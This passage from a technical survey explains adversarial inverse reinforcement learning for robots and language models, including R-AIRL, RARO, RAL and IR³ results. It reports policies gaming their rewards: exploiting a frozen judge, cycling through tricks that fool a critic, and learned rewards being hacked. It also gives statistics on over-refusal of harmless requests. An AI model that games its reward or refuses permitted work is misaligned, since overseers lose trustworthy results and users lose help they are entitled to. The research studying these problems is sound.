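| Longer-legged ant in a maze | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
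| Longer-legged ant pushing a block | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Crossing a row of lava cells | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Options helped in most cases, especially when the ant had to complete several steps in order. But the researchers moved the trained policy to the new environment instead of training a new one on the frozen reward. So the scores show that a policy made of options is more robust than AIRL's single policy, but they don't show whether the rewards learned with options are better.

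The learned reward may not work after training because, in theory, the method recovers each option's reward only up to a constant, which can differ between options. Adding the same constant to every option's reward is harmless in a task that never ends, but different constants reward the agent for staying in the option with the largest one. If the reward for holding the plate is one unit too high at every step and the reward for lowering it is correct, a policy trained on those rewards might hold the plate forever.

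### Motion priors for simulated characters

Computer animation offers a test of whether a reward must be learned again for each policy. *AMP* (2021), short for adversarial motion priors, trains a simulated character to perform a task in the style of recorded movements. A discriminator learns to distinguish the character's movements from the recordings, and its output provides a style reward for reinforcement learning. The designer doesn't have to choose which recording the character should follow at each moment, because training selects and blends movements automatically.

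This discriminator trains alongside the character's policy. A second character with a different task needs a new discriminator because the old one learned to recognise the first character's faults.

In 2025, Mu and colleagues proposed score-matching motion priors (SMP), which replace the discriminator with a diffusion model that they train on the recordings once and then freeze. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) sets out the reward. The method adds noise to a movement at three fixed levels, and the frozen model tries to predict the noise. With eₖ for the squared error at level k and μₖ for a running mean of that error,

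reward = exp(−κ · average of eₖ/μₖ over the three levels)

where κ sets the scale. Movements like the recordings usually produce small errors and therefore high rewards. *ExpertGen* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline for robot control, describes the prior as reusable and stationary, because training a new policy requires neither adversarial updates nor the original recordings.

The reward may not be entirely stationary even though the model is frozen. If the running mean comes from the policy's own movements, a policy that halves all its errors eventually halves the mean too. With κ = 1, an average movement earns exp(−1), or about 0.37, both before and after the improvement. Reusing the reward would therefore require freezing the means as well.

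With SMP, as with other frozen diffusion models, a policy may find strange movements that have a low error. AMP's discriminator could learn to reject them.

Neither prior recovers the performer's goal. A prior trained on a recording of someone walking to a door captures how the person walks, but a separate task reward has to specify the door as the goal. A frozen prior is easier to reuse than AIRL's reward because it doesn't have to represent the goal. It may still need adjustment. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* adds an adapter to the frozen model that changes the preferred style with the situation.

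### States that the samples never reached

In adversarial IRL, the reward comes from samples of the expert and the policy, and it can be accurate only where those samples lie. A state and action contribute to the discriminator's loss in proportion to how often the expert and the policy visit them:

−ρ_E(s, a) log D(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a))

If both frequencies are zero at a state, the loss is the same for every value of D there, so the reward at that state depends only on how the network extrapolates from other states.

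Suppose a rim around the counter keeps plates from falling during training. AIRL learns a g of about −2.30 for the counter and 0.14 for the rack, but the network might assign the floor any value, such as 1. Nobody would notice this until someone removed the rim and a new policy trained on this reward learned to drop plates on the floor.

Successful imitation makes the problem worse, because a policy that behaves like the expert stops reaching states the expert never visits. EPIC's regret bound is weaker when a new policy often visits states that are rare in the coverage distribution. If dropped plates make up 0.1% of that distribution but half of the new policy's steps, the bound's multiplier K is at least 500. If they are missing from the distribution, no finite K exists and the bound doesn't apply, however well the two rewards agree elsewhere.

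Old samples help somewhat, since early policies make mistakes that later ones avoid. But they show only that the expert avoids a state, not how bad the state is. Twenty demonstrations can't distinguish an outcome the expert allows once in a thousand attempts from one it allows once in a million. The learned reward may correctly rate the floor and a nearby shelf lower than the rack but still rank those two in the wrong order, which matters when the rack is full and the policy must choose between them.

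Poor coverage may explain why new controllers trained with guided cost learning's frozen pouring cost succeeded only 34% of the time. It may also explain why, on the disabled ant, three methods each scored less than half as much as training with the true reward. An ant that crawls on two legs passes through postures that a healthy running ant rarely enters, so the demonstrations contain little information about them.

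### An experiment that varies coverage

Published tests usually change several things at once: the environment, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the states the new policy visits. A decisive experiment would separate the effects of these changes, using simulated robots with known state-only rewards.

Researchers would train AIRL once with the usual starting states and once with random ones. The expert and the policy would need the same random starting states, because otherwise AIRL's reward reflects the difference in how often they visit each state. A maximum-likelihood method would provide a non-adversarial comparison, and a cloned policy's log-probabilities would provide a reward that should fail. For each frozen reward, researchers would measure the EPIC distance from the true reward, using a broad coverage distribution, and train new policies with both PPO and SAC. They would also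 train policies on the true reward with the same algorithms and number of steps.

In one group of new environments, the best behaviour would stay within states that the training samples covered, for example when two commands are swapped. In the other group, it would require states the samples didn't cover, for example when a robot has to crawl.

If AIRL's reward works in the covered environments but fails in the others, and random starting states fix most of the failures, the sampler's coverage is the main limit. If the reward fails even in covered environments and its EPIC distance is large, AIRL hasn't separated the reward from the dynamics. If the distance is small but the new policies still do badly, the reward is sound and the problem is the algorithm that optimises it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this explains part of the poor transfer.

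## The same methods applied to language models

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To apply inverse reinforcement learning, researchers treat the prompt and the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the model's probabilities for the next token as the policy. The dynamics are known and deterministic, because each new token is added to the end of the text. A demonstration is an answer from a person or a stronger model, sometimes with the written reasoning (a *trace*) that led to it. Behavioural cloning on such data is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT).

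With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute Z by listing them. Sampling is easy, however, because the language model is both the policy and the sampler. The exact probability of any text it writes is the product of its token probabilities.

That product is less useful when the model reasons before it answers. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point out that the probability of the answer alone is a sum over every reasoning trace that could lead to it. Fitting the model to expert answers by maximum likelihood requires this sum, which is again too large to compute. They avoid it by learning a reward for answers and training the model on that reward.

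Such training usually includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, typically the model before training. The best policy is then the distribution from relative entropy IRL, with the reference model as the baseline, a separate Z for each question, and the reward divided by the strength of the penalty. The likelihood gradient is again based on the difference between an average over the expert's answers and an average over the best policy's answers. Cai and colleagues estimate the best policy's average using answers from the current policy without importance weights, so the gradient is exact only if the current policy is already optimal for the current reward.

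### Every text has only one predecessor

AIRL's recovery theorem assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable. Text meets the first condition but not the second, which requires a chain of links between any two texts. Two texts are linked if both can follow the same text, which means they differ only in their last token. "The plate is wet" and "The plate is clean" are linked because both can follow "The plate is". But "The rack is wet" can only follow "The rack is", so no chain of links connects it to the other two.

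As a result, the expert's behaviour puts no constraint at all on AIRL's reward g. At the optimum, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) must equal log π_E(a | s) for every token. Choose any function g, set h to zero at the prompt, and compute h for each longer text from

h(s′) = [log π_E(a | s) − g(s) + h(s)] / γ

Each text s′ has only one predecessor, so the formula gives h(s′) a single value whatever g is. In the plate task, the plate could reach the rack either from the counter or from the rack itself, so h(rack) had to satisfy two equations, which determined g. With text, even a g of zero everywhere fits perfectly. If γ is 1, h is then the log-probability of the text so far, and an engineer who kept only g would lose everything the method had learned.

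Merging all finished texts into a single end state could restore the links, because any text could stop at its next token. But then an unfinished text would earn the same reward whether the model stopped there or went on, so the reward could not depend on whether an answer was finished. Recovering the reward would also depend on how likely the expert was to stop mid-sentence, and demonstrations contain almost no information about that.

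When γ is 1, the values of f along a text add up to the expert's log-probability for the whole text, regardless of how f is divided between g and h. Demonstrations can therefore determine how to rank complete answers to the same question, but not how much credit each step deserves. Learning a reward for individual steps requires some other source of information.

The failure also matters less for language models than for robots. Adding a token to a text always has the same effect, so nothing corresponds to swapping the robot arm's commands. The relevant changes are new questions, new answers and new models to train.

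### Where the negative samples come from

Despite its name, reasoning adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (R-AIRL) leaves the policy's log-probability out of its discriminator, and so do three other recent methods. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces R-AIRL, which learns from expert traces to score reasoning steps. Cai and colleagues' relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization (RARO) trains a policy together with a critic that compares pairs of answers. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), which trains a separate judge on final answers. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the reward that a finished model was trained on.

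All four train a classifier, but they differ in what it has to tell apart from the expert's text.

| Method | Negative samples | Refreshed during training | Correct answers as extra supervision | Evidence about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL | Policy traces with a different final answer from the expert's, and corrupted expert traces | Yes | Yes | Ranking new answers, locating errors |
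| RARO | The policy's answers | Yes | No | Choosing among new answers |
| RAL | The policy's answers | Yes | No, but some prompts describe a correct answer | Correlation with errors during training |
| IR³ | Answers from the model before its final training | No | No | Comparison with the known reward, training new policies |

R-AIRL sorts the policy's traces by their final answer, because a classifier trained to separate all expert traces from all policy traces could succeed by recognising the expert's writing style. Policy traces that agree with the expert's answer count as positive, along with the expert's own traces, and the rest count as negative. The researchers also corrupt some expert traces, for example by changing a number or an arithmetic sign, and add them to the negatives. The stored samples come from the 50 most recent batches.

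On a maths problem whose reference answer is correct, comparing the two answers is what a verifier (a program that checks answers) does, although the paper describes this as learning without one. The extra supervision accounts for much of the result. With a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the policy solved 31% of problems without the sorting and 56% with it. A correct trace outscored an incorrect one 62% of the time without sorting, 77% with sorting, and 85% with sorting and all the corruptions, although the corruptions did not make the policy more accurate.

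RARO uses no such labels. One language model serves as both policy and critic, and the critic writes out its reasoning before it picks the expert's answer from a pair or declares a tie. In one setting that Cai and colleagues tested, a tie gives the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6. When the two answers are indistinguishable, guessing earns the critic 0.5 on average, so it does better to declare a tie. The policy then receives a steady 0.6 instead of a random sequence of zeros and ones. Half of the critic's pairs use the policy's latest answers, and half use answers from a buffer of all earlier ones.

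RAL's judge is given the question and a single answer, without the reasoning, and the reward is D, the judge's probability that the answer came from the reference set. Bou and colleagues skip updates to the judge when its recent accuracy is too high, so that it does not improve too much faster than the policy. Training uses no correctness labels, but the judge's instructions include some information about what makes an answer correct. For multiplication, they describe the reference answers as exact products, and for an arithmetic puzzle they list the rules for a valid solution.

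On a question with one correct answer, the best possible judge would be a verifier. Suppose the references are always right and the policy is right 95% of the time. A wrong answer can only come from the policy, so D is 0. For a right answer, D is 1/(1 + 0.95), or about 0.51. This judge classifies only 52.5% of samples correctly, barely better than chance, but its reward separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Multiplication is therefore a favourable case. When many answers are acceptable, as with an essay, the judge can also penalise good answers that differ from the references only in style.

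IR³ begins with a model that has undergone *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a reward model fitted to human comparisons supplies the reward. For each prompt, Beigi and colleagues take one response from this model and four from the same model before RLHF. A separate network R learns to identify the trained model's response, and it gives response i the probability

exp R(i) / Σ exp R(j), summed over the five responses

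If the trained model's response scores 2 and the other four score 0, this probability is 65%. The original model's density and Z appear in every term and cancel, so the method needs neither. As in relative entropy IRL, all the samples are generated before reward learning starts. The scores are determined only up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons between responses to that prompt.

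### What the policies gained

The three methods that train a policy alongside the reward use *group relative policy optimisation*, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Any constant added to the reward of every answer to a question therefore cancels. RAL's reward is always positive, but it doesn't favour longer answers the way GAIL's can favour longer episodes, because each answer receives a single score for the whole answer.

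R-AIRL scores only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token. But the policy update averages the scores over the whole trace and gives every token the same credit, so the policy gets no information about which step was wrong, even when every token is scored. Scoring only the last token worked best in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, one model reached 85.8% with the sparse reward and 38.4% with the dense one.

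The table gives the percentage scores of several policies. The last column shows reinforcement learning with a verifier. The RAL rows use judges with 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other two tasks.

| Method and task | Policy | SFT | Learned reward | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL, school maths (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
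| R-AIRL, mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| RARO, making 24 from four numbers | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| RARO, harder maths (DeepMath) | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| RAL, four-digit multiplication | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| RAL, number puzzle written as code | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| RAL, chemical formulas | Qwen3, 8 billion | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

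R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations when the best of its three versions is chosen for each combination. The gains were 14 to 16 points on GSM8K, but at most about 2.5 points on MMLU-Pro and medical exam questions, where the confidence intervals overlapped. Training with a verifier did better than R-AIRL in all nine combinations. Both kinds of training compare the policy's answers with the reference answers, so the learned reward brought no advantage over using that comparison directly.

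RARO is a cleaner test because its critic gets no correctness labels. On DeepMath, its lead over the best alternative without a verifier grew from 3.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 8.2 at 7 billion. RARO was also used to train models to write poems, which no program can check. GPT-5 judged the largest policy's poems better than the expert's in 25% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% for SFT. However, the expert answers for the number puzzle came from GPT-5, so that experiment measures how well a small model learns from a much stronger one.

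Bou and colleagues report that RAL matches or beats training with a verifier, but they trained RAL for longer than the baselines and reported each method's best score on the evaluation set. The best judges were also larger than the policies, and a 32-billion-parameter judge may have learned a lot about arithmetic that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy hasn't. When the judge was the same size as the policy, RAL scored 86.1% on multiplication and 71.8% on the code puzzle, both well below the scores from training with a verifier.

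On chemical formulas, RAL scored 77.3% even when its judge was the same size as the policy, compared with 67.9% for the verifier. This is likely because a verifier gives every answer in a group the same reward if all are wrong, so the policy learns nothing from that group. The judge can still rank a formula with one extra atom above one with ten extra. But plain SFT reached 94.5% on this task, so reinforcement learning of either kind was a poor choice for it. On multiplication, SFT failed because it trained the policy to write the product without intermediate steps.

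The most open-ended task was to write an abstract for a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health, given only its title. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract side by side and had to identify the generated one. RAL's abstracts fooled five language models 35% of the time on average, compared with 4% for SFT and about 1% or less for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They fooled people with biomedical training 55% of the time, but the policy had already fooled people 44% of the time before RAL, so the improvement is less clear with human readers. The test also measures only how closely an abstract resembles a real one, not the quality of the proposed research.

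### Testing the rewards by themselves

As with robots, a better policy doesn't prove that the final reward is good. One can test the reward separately by using it to rank newly sampled answers. With 16 answers per question, the answer that R-AIRL's reward scored highest was correct more often than a random one in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the dense version that had trained poorly on GSM8K. Ranking raised its accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%, still far below the 85.8% that the sparse policy reached without ranking. Most of the other gains were between 1 and 7 points.

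The R-AIRL rewards also worked on answers from a model they had not been trained alongside. When rewards built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 were used to rank answers from a Qwen2.5 model that had undergone only SFT, results improved by 1.9 to 13 points across all 18 combinations of reward and test dataset. Surprisingly, rewards trained on medical questions helped with school maths exactly as much as rewards trained on school maths. If the figures are right, the rewards may measure something general, such as whether a trace is coherent, more than knowledge of a subject.

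With many samples, choosing the most common answer also works well, so the reward is most useful when there are only a few. The best results came from a majority vote that weighted each answer by its reward.

Cai and colleagues used RARO's critic to run a knockout tournament, in which it compares answers in pairs and the winners advance. With 16 answers per question, accuracy on DeepMath rose from 41.3% to 53.6% for the smallest model and from 49.1% to 57.9% for the middle one. Choosing between two policy answers goes beyond the critic's training, where it always compared an expert's answer with the policy's. But the answers came from the policy it had trained with, which shares its weights. The tournament therefore shows that the final critic is useful, but not that another model could learn from it.

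The demonstrations alone can't determine the reward for each step, but R-AIRL's corrupted traces add information. A corrupted trace is identical to the expert's until the altered number. Because the classifier receives only the text up to each token, it can't distinguish the two traces before the alteration. To test whether the reward falls there, the researchers changed one number or operator in correct GSM8K traces and looked for the largest drop in reward. With the dense version, the largest drop was within one token of the change in 48 to 66% of cases, 36 to 54 percentage points above chance. The paper's headline figure of 86.1% comes from the coarser version and a window of seven tokens on either side, for which chance gives 56%.

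This is good evidence that the classifier can locate such errors. However, the test used the same kinds of alteration as the training, so it provides little evidence about mistakes a model makes by itself, such as choosing the wrong method. The paper offers individual examples for those mistakes.

The evidence about RAL's reward comes from training. On multiplication, the judge's scores stayed correlated with the size of the policy's errors even as the judge's accuracy approached 50%, much as one would expect from the calculation above. Bou and colleagues suggest discarding the judge after training.

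IR³ provides the most direct test, because the researchers knew the true reward. They repeated the experiment with five published reward models, each used to train a version of Llama 2 7B. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, although the paper's introduction reports at least 0.89 in every case. They then trained a new policy on each reconstructed reward, starting again from the original model. GPT-4 preferred the new policy's responses to those of the original RLHF model 46 to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

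On average, the new policies achieved 94% of the original gain in true reward. *Direct preference optimisation*, which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, achieved 99%. Someone who only wants to copy the trained model therefore doesn't need the reconstructed reward, but it has the advantage that one can inspect and edit it.

Beigi and colleagues did this to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model. They broke the reconstructed reward into features and found those that were unusually active in a small set of known hacked responses. They then edited the reward to penalise these features and trained the RLHF model further on it. In one experiment, this improved the policy from which the reward had been reconstructed: refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals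 of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

### Frozen and co-trained judges

Ordinary RLHF trains its reward model on a fixed set of responses and then freezes it. The frozen model can't learn to reject new responses that it wrongly scores highly, while a judge trained alongside the policy can.

Bou and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They asked an 8-billion-parameter policy to write a plausible research paper abstract but didn't specify a field. The reference abstracts were all biomedical. They trained one policy using RAL with a co-trained 14-billion-parameter judge, and the other against a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The frozen judge compared each generated abstract with a real one and was told in its prompt that the real ones were biomedical.

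With the frozen judge, the reward rose steadily while the abstracts became nearly all alike. By the end, 125 of 128 were about microplastics and Pacific oysters, and the policy had not learned to write biomedical abstracts. With the co-trained judge, almost all the abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first, then returned to about its starting level.

The experiment shows that a policy can exploit a frozen judge, but it doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. Haiku is a different model from RAL's judge and wasn't trained on the reference abstracts. It also compared pairs and gave a reward of 0 or 1, while RAL's judge scored single abstracts on a continuous scale. Any of these differences could have contributed to the collapse.

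IR³ shows that a frozen reward can work under favourable conditions. Its negative samples all came from the original model, and the reward stayed fixed while the new policies trained. RLHF had penalised departures from the original model, so the samples were never far from the behaviour that the reward had to explain. The new policies trained under the same kind of penalty, which kept their responses close to those in the reward network's training data.

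Co-training also has its own failures. Without its buffer of old answers, RARO scored 35.4% on DeepMath with the smallest model, about the same as SFT's 35.7%, and the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic. Even with the buffer, the rewards oscillated during poetry training. Cai and colleagues add that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training. An engineer who wanted to keep the reward would have to choose which version to save, since the last one might not be the best.

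A fairer comparison would freeze copies of RAL's own judge from several points in training and train a new policy from the start against each copy. Another new policy would train against a judge that kept learning. All would use the same judge model, form of reward and penalty for departing from the original policy. If the policies collapsed only against the frozen copies, that would mean the continued updates prevent the collapse. If a late copy worked as well as the judge that kept learning, co-training would have produced a reusable reward.
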